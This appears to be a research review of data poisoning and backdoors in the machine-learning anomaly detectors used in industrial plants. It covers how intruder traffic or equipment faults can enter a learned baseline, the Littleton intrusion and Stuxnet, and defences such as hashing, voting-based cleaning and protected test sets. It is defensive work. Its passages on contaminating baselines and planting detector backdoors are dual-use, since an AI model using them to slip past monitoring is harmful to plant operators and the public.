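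*BALLAST* (2026) describes a defence against poisoning that compares the rate at which a tank fills or empties with the rated performance of its pumps and valves. A worn pump moves less water than its rating, so it could trigger a false poisoning warning. The developers have not tested the warning on equipment that is really wearing out.

The same overlap could let a learned fault hide an attack. Suppose a valve was leaking when engineers collected the training data, so the detector learned that the tank level falls slowly when the pump is off. If an attacker later drains the tank at the same rate, the readings match the baseline. The attacker needs no access to the training data and may not know about the leak. The detector would probably still flag a much faster loss of water, or one that also changed signals the leak did not affect.

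No known experiment directly tests whether a detector that learns equipment faults as normal then misses attacks. Ozbek and colleagues contaminated their training data with attacks, and *Serial-OE* used faults for both contamination and testing. Walita and colleagues found that data poisoned to hide one attack often hid others, which makes the effect plausible, but they did not use equipment faults. A direct test could use the two leaks that Ahmed's team recorded, one caused by a fault and the other by an attack. Researchers would train one detector on clean data and another on data that includes the leak caused by the fault, then compare how often each missed the attack.

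### What happens after a missed fault

A fault doesn't change its behaviour to avoid the detector, whereas an attacker can stop before a reading reaches an alarm limit or falsify the instruments that would reveal the damage. A worn bearing keeps getting worse, so an inspector who misses it this month may find it next month, but the damage continues in the meantime. Sun and colleagues note that gradual wear can lead to complete failure and damage other parts, and a failed seal or an overheated motor can also endanger staff.

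According to Ahmed and colleagues, staff who mistake a fault for an attack may shut down a whole plant unnecessarily. If they mistake an attack for a fault, they may replace a part and leave the intruder with access.

Vibration checks can catch a fault that the detector has learned as normal if staff compare the readings with those from when the machine was new or with a fixed engineering limit. In the bearing example, a limit of 4.5 would raise an alarm in month 6. Comparing each measurement with last month's would repeat the detector's mistake. Inspectors may also find leaks, noise or heat that the detector's sensors don't measure. CISA and its partners advise training staff to check AI output with their own senses and with separate vibration or temperature sensors.

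Fixed alarms are dependable only for the conditions they measure, and they often go off late. In Tveten and Stakkeland's experiment, an alarm at 130°C caught all the simulated faults, typically 15 minutes before failure. The adaptive detectors missed 3% to 10% of the faults but typically gave 42 to 56 minutes' warning. The alarm caught every fault because the simulation was designed so that each one heated a sensor past 130°C before the motor failed at 145°C. Tveten and Stakkeland warn that in a real motor, a hot spot could cause a failure before any sensor registers it.

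Electrical protection can also miss faults. Ahsan and colleagues explain that a short circuit between solar panel lines can go undetected in weak sunlight because the current is too small to melt the fuse.

A fixed alarm gives little protection against a miscalibrated sensor if the alarm relies on that sensor's readings. With the pressure sensor that reads 6 units too low, an alarm set at 60 would not sound until the true pressure reached 66. A separate, recently calibrated gauge would show the difference.

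## What is known from working plants

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which a poisoned detector hid an attack or a fault in an operating plant. A short search of web pages and news reports in late 2026 found none. Hershkovitz (2026) highlights four prominent cases of data poisoning in *Data Poisoning Primer*, none of which involves an industrial plant. They concern Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the public datasets Wikipedia and LAION, a Russian-linked network that placed manipulated material in Wikipedia, and a research study on the drug warfarin.

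The chief executive of the security firm BlastWave said in a Nozomi Networks press release, *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (July 2026), that attackers already use AI to "poison the very models meant to automate the network". He named no incident, and BlastWave sells protection against attackers who use AI.

The closest evidence on equipment faults is the pump study by Sun and colleagues, in which continuous adaptation hid two real seal faults. However, the study compared methods on recorded data, and no operator was relying on the detector.

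### Why a real case might stay unknown

If poisoning works, the detector raises no alert, so staff have to learn about the attack some other way. They may blame the damage on worn equipment or an ordinary false negative. If the plant kept no copy of the original data, investigators can't retrain the detector for comparison, so they can't confirm that bad training data caused the miss.

Companies also have little reason to publicise an intrusion. In November 2023 the FBI told a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that it was one of about 200 critical infrastructure organisations that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had broken into. Dragos, the utility's security supplier, published a case study in 2025, and *Inside a Chinese State-Sponsored Group's Infiltration of a U.S. Utility* calls the intrusion the group's first confirmed presence in a US electric grid. It took more than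 a year for one confirmed grid case to become public, though not all of the 200 organisations were electric utilities.

Surveys can count incidents that companies haven't described in public, though not those that nobody noticed. According to Channel Post MEA's *21.5% of Organizations Experienced an ICS/OT Cyber Incident in Past Year*, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed more than 330 professionals in 2025 with sponsorship from the security company OPSWAT. The 21.5% corresponds to roughly 70 respondents.

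A rough calculation shows how little the lack of reports rules out. Suppose that staff notice one in five attacks hidden by poisoning, that investigators trace one in five of those to the training data, and that companies publish one in four of the traced cases. Each attack then has a 1% chance of becoming publicly known, and the chance that N attacks produce no public case at all is

0.99^N

With 50 attacks, the chance that none would be reported is about 60%, and it falls to 5% only at about 300 attacks. The three fractions used here are guesses, and higher ones would make the lack of reports more informative. On these figures, it is evidence against hundreds of hidden attacks but does little to distinguish between none and a few dozen.

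### How commercial products learn a baseline

In 2020 NIST published laboratory tests of four commercial monitoring products (McCarthy, Powell and colleagues, *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*). The researchers installed the products one at a time on a pair of robot arms that tended simulated machines, on a simulated chemical plant, or on both. The simulated plant was the Tennessee Eastman process that Kravchik's team later attacked.

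The products worked in three ways:

- Two products compared network traffic with an earlier baseline, which the team says "is assumed to be normal at the time that it is captured".
- One also ran small programs on or near computers and controllers, and compared their behaviour with a baseline that staff had reviewed and accepted as normal.
- One compared readings in the historian with operating limits that engineers had set. It could miss an attack that stayed within those limits, but it had no learned baseline to contaminate.

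The team introduced anomalies such as new devices, altered PLC programs and data sent to the internet, and reported successful detection in 16 classes. The tests were meant to show what the products could detect, so the results don't include a miss rate for a baseline that already contains an attack. Before installing one of the products, the team did put a harmless antivirus test file on a workstation. Software can recognise a known file like this without a baseline, but it may not recognise an intruder who uses the plant's own tools.

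Microsoft's *Create a learned baseline of OT alerts* says that the company's network sensor normally needs a learning period of two to six weeks, depending on the size and complexity of the network. A device that appears later gets its own seven-day learning period. Lecture notes from LMU (2026) recommend recording at least two to four weeks, including scheduled maintenance, and longer for seasonal processes.

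Microsoft says that during those weeks the sensor still raises alerts about malware, protocol violations and some other anomalies, but not about departures from the baseline, which isn't finished yet. After that, the sensor phases in the missing alerts as each part of the baseline becomes stable. If traffic changes a great deal, the sensor may extend the learning period for some kinds of alert.

An intruder's traffic could therefore become part of the baseline if it looks like ordinary administration. Suppose someone with a stolen password connects from an office computer to an engineering workstation every night while the sensor is learning. They use a standard remote desktop program, so there is no malware to recognise. According to another version of the Microsoft page, "any regularly detected activity" becomes baseline traffic. When the learning period ends, the nightly connection could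 count as normal unless an engineer notices it and asks who is making it.

The two versions of the page also differ on how learning ends. In one, staff should switch it off by hand once the network is stable, while in the other it ends automatically when the sensor detects less new traffic. Neither condition tests whether the traffic is legitimate, and an intruder who does the same thing every night soon stops producing new traffic.

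Staff can also change the baseline. When an alert concerns authorised work, they can set the sensor to learn the activity, and similar activity then raises no further alerts. This reduces false alarms, but a tired or hurried employee could approve an intruder's connection by mistake, which would have the same effect as contaminated training data.

Nozomi Networks, another manufacturer, has its system learn network traffic and process values separately. According to the company's *Learning*, the system decides separately for each device and part of the network when the learning period is over. By default, it also compares deviations with the network as a whole, so a new device similar to existing ones raises no alert. This reduces false alarms when a plant adds equipment, but one contaminated connection might also make similar connections elsewhere look normal, a possibility the documentation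 does not discuss. Claroty, a third manufacturer, builds a baseline for every device and groups devices into zones, so that traffic between zones that don't normally communicate stands out.

These network baselines appear to be more like lists of known devices, connections and commands than like the autoencoders in the laboratory experiments, so the miss rates measured on SWaT can't be applied to them. A list may even be easier to contaminate, because any connection on it counts as normal, however small its share of the traffic. But engineers can read a list and question an entry they don't recognise, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

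### The intrusion at Littleton

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments supplies two small towns northwest of Boston. Dragos told SecurityWeek that Volt Typhoon had been in the utility's network since February 2023 (*China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*). The FBI called the utility in mid-November, at most 289 days after the intrusion began. The reported total of more than 300 days probably includes time after the call, because federal officials asked to keep watching the intruders and left the network exposed for about another month.

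Any learning period of two to six weeks that began between February and early October would have fallen entirely within the intrusion. The utility was installing monitoring equipment at the time. Nick Lawler of the utility told the American Public Power Association, which had helped arrange the equipment, that the sensors had been in place for "about a month or two" when the FBI called.

No public account says that the sensors had learned a baseline during those weeks, or that they failed to raise an alert because they had learned the intruders' activity as normal. The first warning came from the FBI rather than the sensors, but a simpler explanation is that the sensors may not have been fully set up by then. Dragos says that its platform was still being introduced, and that after the discovery the utility skipped the planned schedule to get it running quickly.

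The sensors proved useful once people knew there was an intruder. Dragos's analysts found the group moving between computers through file sharing and remote desktop connections, "close to the utility's OT", and the utility used the sensors to work out how far the intrusion had spread. So even if a baseline had absorbed the intruders' traffic and the detector had raised no alert, an analyst who knew what to look for could still have found that traffic in the recorded data.

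The published accounts disagree on several points. The Record reports that the utility contacted Dragos only after it discovered the intrusion, whereas Dragos and the American Public Power Association say the installation had already begun by then. The two organizations are probably right, since both were involved, although both had an interest in presenting the project as a success. The Record also says a different manager took the FBI's call.

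More importantly, the sources disagree about how close the intruders came to the equipment that runs the grid. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a press article on the case, separation between parts of the network kept them out of the OT network. But Lawler described a flat network in which anyone with an administrator's password could reach everything, and Dragos lists mixed office and OT traffic among the utility's problems. If the traffic was mixed, a sensor learning the OT network could have recorded the intruders too.

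The group was spying and is not reported to have altered any readings or commands. It took information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid. Walita and colleagues doubted that an attacker would know enough about a process to prepare poisoned data, but such stolen documents could supply part of that knowledge. The documents would not replace the accurate simulation that Kravchik's team needed for its chemical plant attacks.

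### Faked readings at Natanz and in water utilities

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack in which false data hid physical damage. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes how this malware sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by changing their speed and pressure, so that they failed without apparent cause. Stuxnet also recorded readings from normal operation and played them back during the sabotage, so the operators saw a healthy process on their screens.

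The replayed readings deceived the operators without changing what any detector had learned. A learned detector given the same readings would probably have classed them as normal too, but that would have been evasion rather than poisoning. It might still have detected that the readings repeated exactly, or that they did not match those from another sensor outside the attacker's control.

Replayed readings could contaminate a detector if engineers later used them as training data, though the effect would differ from that in the SWaT experiments. The copied values are normal, so training on them would not make the detector accept a damaging speed, but it might make the detector accept exact repetition, which is one of the few signs of a replay.

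An Iran-linked group spent 18 months assembling tools to rewrite PLC programs and fake the values operators see. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises the research, which Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published on 30 November. The group's targets included US water and wastewater utilities and the British energy sector. It reached the controllers directly over the internet and used genuine engineering software, so its traffic resembled an engineer's normal session.

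The summary mentions no learned detector, and the group apparently had no need to poison one. Its methods could still contaminate training data as a side effect. If an altered PLC program ran unnoticed for several weeks, the historian would record the changed process, and a detector retrained on that data could learn to treat the change as normal.

### How many plants use learned detection

There is no reliable count of plants that use learned anomaly detection. The closest figure comes from the survey behind the July 2026 press release. Takepoint Research ran the survey, and Nozomi Networks, BlastWave and the trade publication Industrial Cyber sponsored it. Nozomi Networks reports that 31.5% of respondents named network monitoring and anomaly detection as a use of AI in OT security, and 33.8% named threat detection and alerting.

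These percentages are hard to interpret. The press release doesn't give the number of respondents, and it is unclear whether the 31.5% includes trials. Almost 88% said they were using, testing, evaluating or planning AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function. People who answer a survey about AI may be more interested in it than the average plant manager. But some respondents may use a product that learns a baseline without thinking of it as AI, which would make the figure too low. Two of the sponsors sell OT security products and benefit if AI appears widespread and in need of protection.

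A larger survey by Cisco and Sapio Research gives a higher figure. Of more than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries, 61% said their organisations were running AI in live operations, and 20% considered their deployments mature (RCR Wireless, 2026). The survey covered industrial AI of every kind, so the 61% can't be read as the share of plants with learned detectors. Cisco, which published the results, sells networking equipment for such systems, and 97% of respondents expected AI to increase their need for connectivity.

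### Whether attackers need poisoning

Specialists can reasonably disagree about how much attention to give poisoning. One view is that attackers rarely need it, because an attacker who can get in through an exposed controller or an unpatched firewall and then use ordinary tools has little reason to spend months changing what a detector has learned.

The known attacks mostly support this view. Volt Typhoon enters through vulnerable routers and then uses modified versions of legitimate administration tools instead of conventional malware (Fortune, 2024). An analyst at MITRE also says the group avoids custom tools, which affects how defenders can detect it. At Littleton, a security contractor had failed to install a firewall update, and the utility had not regularly changed the passwords for key systems. The group that targeted water utilities found controllers that anyone could reach from the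 internet.

Poisoning process data also takes knowledge that even skilled attackers often lack. The attacker has to understand the detector as well as the process. Cary and Cebul note that attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting, and still made mistakes. In a 2017 attack on an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia, an error in the malware shut the plant down before the attackers could do physical damage.

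If the 31.5% figure roughly held for plants in general, about two thirds would have no learned network detector to poison. Some of the remaining third would probably miss a careful intruder even without poisoning.

The opposing view is mainly that training data will become more valuable to attackers as more plants rely on learned detectors and as those detectors begin to act without human approval. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after discussions with nearly 70 participants from industry, government and the security community, urges the US government to enable AI-based defences in OT. Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* reports that official guidance on AI in OT already lists data poisoning as a risk.

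Some products already act automatically on a learned baseline. Trend Micro documents one for industrial computers that can take preventive action, not just raise an alert, when behaviour departs from the baseline. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experimental agent that learned from 14 days of network traffic and uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot a live process.

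Automatic response would make a contaminated baseline more dangerous. When the detector misses an attack, the response doesn't start, and staff who expect the system to respond may be watching less closely. A poisoned detector can also classify normal operation as an attack, as the pressure detector did once the gradual falsification stopped. If a person handles the alarms, these false ones are a nuisance and perhaps a clue to the poisoning. But an automatic system that restarts equipment in response could interrupt the process repeatedly, so an attacker could cause a disruption just by ending the falsification.

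Few operators seem prepared for manipulation of their AI tools. In the Takepoint survey, just over a third of respondents had controls intended to protect against it, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. But fully automatic systems are still rare. Just 5% reported using AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, in production for OT security.

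The evidence from attacks so far supports the first view much better than the second. It is somewhat one-sided because it comes from intrusions that someone eventually discovered, and successful poisoning would make discovery less likely. But poorly protected plants give attackers easier options, and experiments by Kravchik's team show how much work a deliberate attack on process data can take. The second view applies best to a plant that has already blocked the easier attacks and relies heavily on a learned detector, especially one that can act by itself.

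An intruder can contaminate a detector's baseline by accident. Someone who uses ordinary tools to avoid attention may be present while a new sensor is learning, as could have happened at Littleton, and their activity may become part of the baseline without their knowing that the sensor exists. This takes no knowledge of machine learning or of the physical process. For network detectors, it is probably a more immediate risk than a calculated poisoning campaign. A plant that installs its first sensor because it suspects an intrusion is especially exposed.

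## Protecting the training data and testing the detector

Engineers can guard against contamination at every stage of a detector's life, starting before they record any data. Researchers have experimentally tested data cleaning and detectors that tolerate bad records, but the case for inspecting the plant before collecting data, or for recording where data came from, rests mainly on reasoning about how those measures work.

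### Checking the plant before recording

Staff should look for intruders and faults before the learning period starts, but the detector can't help because it has no baseline yet. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for the power grid, lists several methods that don't need a baseline in its *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025). Staff can compare traffic with signatures of known attacks, search it for traces that investigators shared after earlier intrusions, and look for suspicious settings. They can also ask the owner of each remote connection to confirm it, which is more likely than the other methods to expose an intruder who uses a stolen password and ordinary tools.

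For equipment, the equivalent is to recalibrate sensors against a separate gauge and compare vibration with readings from when the machine was new. If staff can't repair a worn pump before recording begins, they can at least note its condition and give it a fixed alarm limit.

An early experiment on web traffic suggests how much a search for known attacks would miss. For *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues collected 500 hours of traffic from three servers, including real attacks on forum software. The detector Anagram, trained on this traffic without cleaning, caught none of the attack packets in a later test. When the team gave it attack signatures from Snort, an intrusion detection tool, as examples of abnormal content, it caught 17% to 20%.

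### Recording where the data came from

When engineers export data from the historian, they can record which sensors it came from, what period it covers, who exported it and what maintenance took place. They can also compute a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one value. Recomputing the hash before each training run shows whether the file still matches the original.

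A hash would reveal the tampering with stored values that Ozbek and colleagues warn about, but only if engineers compute it before the tampering happens. Each processed version of the data needs its own hash. Engineers also have to store the hashes on a separate system, because an intruder who can change both the data and its hash can make them match. NERC suggests keeping network monitoring systems on an isolated network and requiring two-factor authentication for access.

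If a sensor's reading was already false when it was hashed, the hash will still be valid. Hashing therefore doesn't protect against the gradual falsification that Kravchik's team studied.

Good records make it easier to repair a detector trained on bad data. If a technician discovers in June that a level sensor has been wrong since March, engineers can find every model trained on its readings and remove the affected data. This requires keeping the original data, but process values take up little space. Fifty-one signals logged once a second, as at SWaT, fill about 13 gigabytes a year at eight bytes per value. Full recordings of network traffic are much larger. NERC rates the cost of keeping them as high, and the cost of keeping summaries of who connected to whom as low.

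### Removing suspect records

Cretu and colleagues cleaned their data by letting many small models vote. They divided the first 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained one model on each slice. All 100 models then judged every packet from the next 100 hours:

score = share of models that flag the packet

remove the packet if score > V

A short attack contaminates only a few slices, so most models still flag it. The team trained the final detector on the remaining packets and tested it on the last 100 hours. It tried the method on two detectors that examine packet content, Anagram and Payl. In a further test, it inserted one attack into every slice and into the data for the final model. The table shows the share of attack packets that each detector caught.

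| Server | Anagram, no cleaning | Anagram, cleaned | Payl, no cleaning | Payl, cleaned | Anagram, cleaned, with one attack throughout the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 77% | 29% |
| www | 0% | 100% | 40% | 61% | 38% |
| lists | 0% | 100% | 64% | 87% | 36% |

The figures for cleaned data are close to a best case, because the team used values of V that gave the highest detection rate. A plant that doesn't know which records are attacks couldn't choose V this way. Cleaning also added some false alarms. On www1, Anagram's false-alarm rate rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, which means about 775 false alerts alongside 99 real attack packets.

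The last column shows the method's main weakness. Suppose an attack appears in a share f of the slices, and every model from the other slices flags it. Its score is then 1 − f, so the vote removes it only if

f < 1 − V

With V at 0.35, an attack can survive if it appears in at least 65% of the slices.

The length of the slices also affects which records the vote removes. An intruder who connects for an hour every night appears in one of every eight three-hour slices, scores 0.875 and is removed. With one-day slices, the same intruder appears in every slice, scores zero and stays in the training data. But with three-hour slices, a legitimate backup that runs for an hour every night also scores 0.875. The vote would remove that too, and the finished detector might raise an alert every night. Someone still has to decide which of the unusual records are harmful.

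The vote fails completely if a pump was worn throughout the recording, because every slice contains the wear. For attacks that fill one site's data, Cretu and colleagues proposed that sites share models of the traffic they had removed, since another site may have seen the same attack only briefly. This suits malware that spreads between companies but is less useful for tank levels and pressures, which depend on the individual plant.

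Cleaning can also work against records that an attacker designed to mislead the detector. *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* reports that such records reduced the accuracy of a one-class SVM to 0.5 in most settings. Grouping similar records and discarding the suspicious ones restored accuracy to about its original level on both datasets. The one-class SVM was among the most stable detectors when Ozbek and colleagues added ordinary attack records to SWaT, so resistance to accidental contamination is weak evidence of resistance to a deliberate attack.

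NIST notes that cleaning the training data works better against backdoors when the poison makes up a fairly large share of it. Using fewer poisoned records makes an attack harder to detect but also less likely to succeed. NIST also describes a method that adds each record to the training data in turn and rejects it if the model's accuracy falls. This method requires a trusted, labelled test set, and a single record from a gradual campaign may change the accuracy too little to measure.

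There is less evidence on cleaning industrial data than on contaminating it. In 2026 Kamiguchi and Nishio recovered much of the lost performance by leaving out suspicious sites, though under favourable conditions. The SWaT benchmark from the same year compared detectors on contaminated data without cleaning it first.

### Tolerating the records that remain

Engineers can also choose methods that are less sensitive to a few bad records, such as limits based on medians or the more stable detectors in the SWaT benchmark. These methods help most with accidental contamination, and some catch fewer attacks even when the data are clean.

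A plant can also divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and have the models vote on new readings. NIST lists this approach among defences with provable guarantees. For example, a plant could train 50 models, each on a different set of days, and raise an alarm when at least 26 agree. Suppose 45 of them would flag a certain attack if trained on clean data. Bad data in one set can change only one vote, so the alarm still sounds if no more than 19 sets are contaminated.

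The guarantee fails if an attacker falsifies a sensor for months, because the false readings then reach every set. It also fails if all the models share a threshold or scaling step calculated from the whole archive. Each model also trains on less data from normal operation. When Cretu and colleagues cleaned their data with a single three-hour model, the final detector's false-alarm rate was about 99%, compared with about 0.1% when they used 100 such models.

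### Reviewing each retraining and keeping old models

Retraining changes which events the detector reports, so someone should approve it as they would a change to a PLC program. The reviewer can run the same recent data through the old and new models and look at the events that only the old one flags. The retraining is probably sound if a known change to the plant, such as a new pump, explains those events, but the new model should not go into service if nobody can explain them.

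The reviewer also needs to compare the new baseline with the original, because gradual changes look harmless from one retraining to the next. In the earlier pressure example, false readings moved the baseline by 1.2 units at each retraining. A rule requiring an investigation once the baseline was more than 3 units from the original would have stopped the third retraining, when the baseline reached 53.6.

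Concept drift makes this review harder because it can produce more differences than anyone could examine, and because the original baseline goes out of date.

NERC considers it good practice to suppress some alerts during planned maintenance, such as a turbine overhaul, to avoid false alarms. But if the detector keeps learning during that time, unusual activity can enter the baseline without an alert. Engineers should leave data from those hours out of the training set unless they have checked it.

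Keeping old models lets staff go back to one they trust. Staff need to store each model with its threshold, its scaling values and a record of its training data, since it may not work properly without them. CISA and its partners also recommend keeping a known good state and testing AI systems away from production equipment before using them there.

Going back only one version may not be enough. After the five retrainings in the pressure example, the previous version still had a baseline of 54.8 and accepted readings up to 60.8. If a bearing has been wearing out for six months, the plant needs a model from before the wear began. Staff also have to remove the bad records before they retrain.

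### Testing every new model for blind spots

The most direct test for a learned blind spot is to run a protected set of known attacks and faults through every new model. The recordings can come from past incidents, from a simulator, or from normal data into which engineers have inserted a fault, as Tveten and Stakkeland did with overheating motors. Engineers must never train on this set or use it to choose the threshold, because that would inflate the test results. They need separate clean data to set the threshold.

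They should compare the results by type as well as on average. The table gives an invented example with 20 recordings of each type.

| Type of event | Caught by the old model | Caught by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| False tank level | 18 | 19 |
| Pump switched off | 17 | 18 |
| Sticking valve | 16 | 17 |
| Bearing wear | 15 | 16 |
| Slow leak | 14 | 7 |
| All events | 80 of 100 | 77 of 100 |

The new model misses half of the leaks that the old one caught, but overall recall falls by only three points, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. If retraining had only changed results at random, all seven changes would be losses about once in 128 times. With five types to compare, a result like this could still occasionally happen by chance. Engineers can retrain several times with different random starting values to check whether the loss persists, then search the training data for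 a leak.

Nijsse and colleagues' poisoning caused a loss of this kind, which did not show up in the overall F1 score. Walita and colleagues found that poison made to hide one attack often hid others, so the protected set may expose such poisoning even if it lacks the exact attack the poison was meant to hide.

To test their procedures as well as the model, engineers could add a known fault to a copy of the training data, retrain the model offline, and check whether the cleaning step removes the fault or testing on the protected set reveals the damage. This would show whether the safeguards work at that plant, at least for that fault.

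A protected set can become outdated when the plant changes. If engineers replace a pump, an old recording of an attack may look abnormal only because the flow was different then, and the detector will appear to catch an attack it would miss if it happened today. The set therefore needs new recordings after major changes, along with recent normal data to measure false alarms.

### Why known attacks cannot rule out a backdoor

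Testing on known attacks can't rule out a backdoor, because the tests are unlikely to include the hidden mark that activates it. If a detector catches all of 300 randomly chosen test attacks, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%, but only for attacks drawn at random in the same way. The 1% figure doesn't apply to attacks by someone who planted a backdoor, because they will deliberately choose the input that the detector accepts.

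Kim, Kim and Euom (2025) demonstrated this problem on SWaT data in *Embedding Semantic Backdoors into Anomaly Detection Models in Industrial Control Systems*. Their altered detector accepted about 69% of the inputs that carried the hidden mark. It still had an F1 score of 0.893 and a recall of 87%, so engineers who saw only those scores might have approved it.

The original detector had scored 0.964, with a recall of 95%, so engineers who had kept it for comparison would have noticed the drop. They still might not have found the cause, and a more careful attacker might have avoided the drop. These figures are only a rough guide. The paper describes the data in one place as normal operation only and in another as recorded during attacks, so it is unclear what the recall measures.

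Some methods look for a backdoor directly, by reconstructing the hidden mark or examining the model's internal signals. NIST says that most of them were designed for image classifiers and fixed marks, and that some cleaning methods failed against backdoors in malware classifiers. It also cites a theoretical result that a backdoor looks the same as a natural feature of the data unless the defender makes assumptions about the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues go further, proving that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that may escape any practical test. It is therefore essential to control who trains the model and on what data.

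### Checks that do not learn from the same data

An independent check can catch an event that the detector has learned as normal, provided it doesn't rely on the same bad data. Physical laws offer one such check. For a tank with straight sides,

change in level per hour = (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank

If 3 cubic metres an hour flow into a tank with an area of 2 square metres, and 2 cubic metres an hour flow out, the level should rise by half a metre an hour. A steady level reading means a sensor is wrong or water is escaping, even if the detector has seen the same combination many times. An attacker who falsifies the flow and level readings together can defeat this check. The check can also fail if engineers estimate the tank's normal behaviour from a contaminated historian instead of its design dimensions.

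A second sensor helps if it doesn't share the first one's supplier and network. A mechanical gauge is much harder to falsify remotely, but staff have to read it often enough to notice a problem in time.

A safety system can shut equipment down at a fixed limit even if the detector raises no alert, but it gives no warning of an intruder who is only copying files. Attackers may also reach the safety system, so it should not depend on the network or readings it is meant to protect against.

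Signature-based network detection can recognise known malware even if the learned baseline includes its traffic. NERC advises operators to check that signatures exist for the industrial protocols they use. Signatures don't help with new attacks, and encryption limits what any network monitor can examine.

When one of these checks finds an event the detector missed, engineers have reason to search the training data for similar events. They can also add a recording of the event to the protected test set.

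### What official documents require and advise

None of the three main official documents on this subject requires operators to show that a detector's training data are free of attacks and faults. Two are voluntary, and the third is a binding standard that is not yet enforceable.

CISA and its partners give the broadest advice for plants in their December 2025 guidance. Besides the measures already described, they recommend controlling who can change training data, protecting the data from deliberate and accidental poisoning, and logging an AI system's inputs and outputs. These actions are voluntary, and the guidance doesn't include a procedure for finding contaminated records or testing for a learned blind spot. It also recommends continually updating models with new plant data to make them more accurate, but gradual poisoning can enter through those updates if they aren't carefully reviewed.

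NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which NIST also describes as voluntary guidance, addresses the problem most directly because it lists industrial detectors that operators retrain on plant data as a target for poisoning. However, it puts this attack in a category of attacks that usually cause a large, general loss of performance, which ordinary test scores reveal. Kravchik's experiments don't fit that category well, because the attacker tried to hide a chosen attack without causing false alarms. An operator who relied on overall scores could miss this kind of poisoning.

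The binding standard covers network monitoring in the more critical parts of the North American power grid. NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires utilities to do the following:

- detect and evaluate anomalous network activity
- keep the data on activity they consider anomalous, at least until they have finished dealing with it
- protect monitoring data from unauthorised deletion or change.

The standard doesn't require a learned baseline. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told NERC in 2023 to address the need for baselines of network traffic, but NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024) explains that the team chose not to prescribe one. A utility can use signatures or other methods instead.

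If a utility trains a detector on its monitoring data, the protection requirement should make it harder to tamper with that data later. NERC's stated aim, though, is to stop intruders from erasing their traces. The standard doesn't require anyone to check whether an intruder was already active when the utility recorded the baseline.

The rule on keeping data doesn't require utilities to keep traffic that they consider normal, which would include an attack that had become part of the baseline. After missing such an attack, investigators might have no training data to examine. The standard also covers only network activity, so it doesn't apply to the training data of a detector that monitors pressures or tank levels.

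According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, the original standard becomes enforceable on 1 October 2028, starting with control centres. A year later, a revised version that FERC approved in August 2026 replaces it, taking full effect in October 2031. The revision extends monitoring to systems that control electronic and physical access, but NERC kept the wording of the detection requirements, so a learned baseline remains optional.
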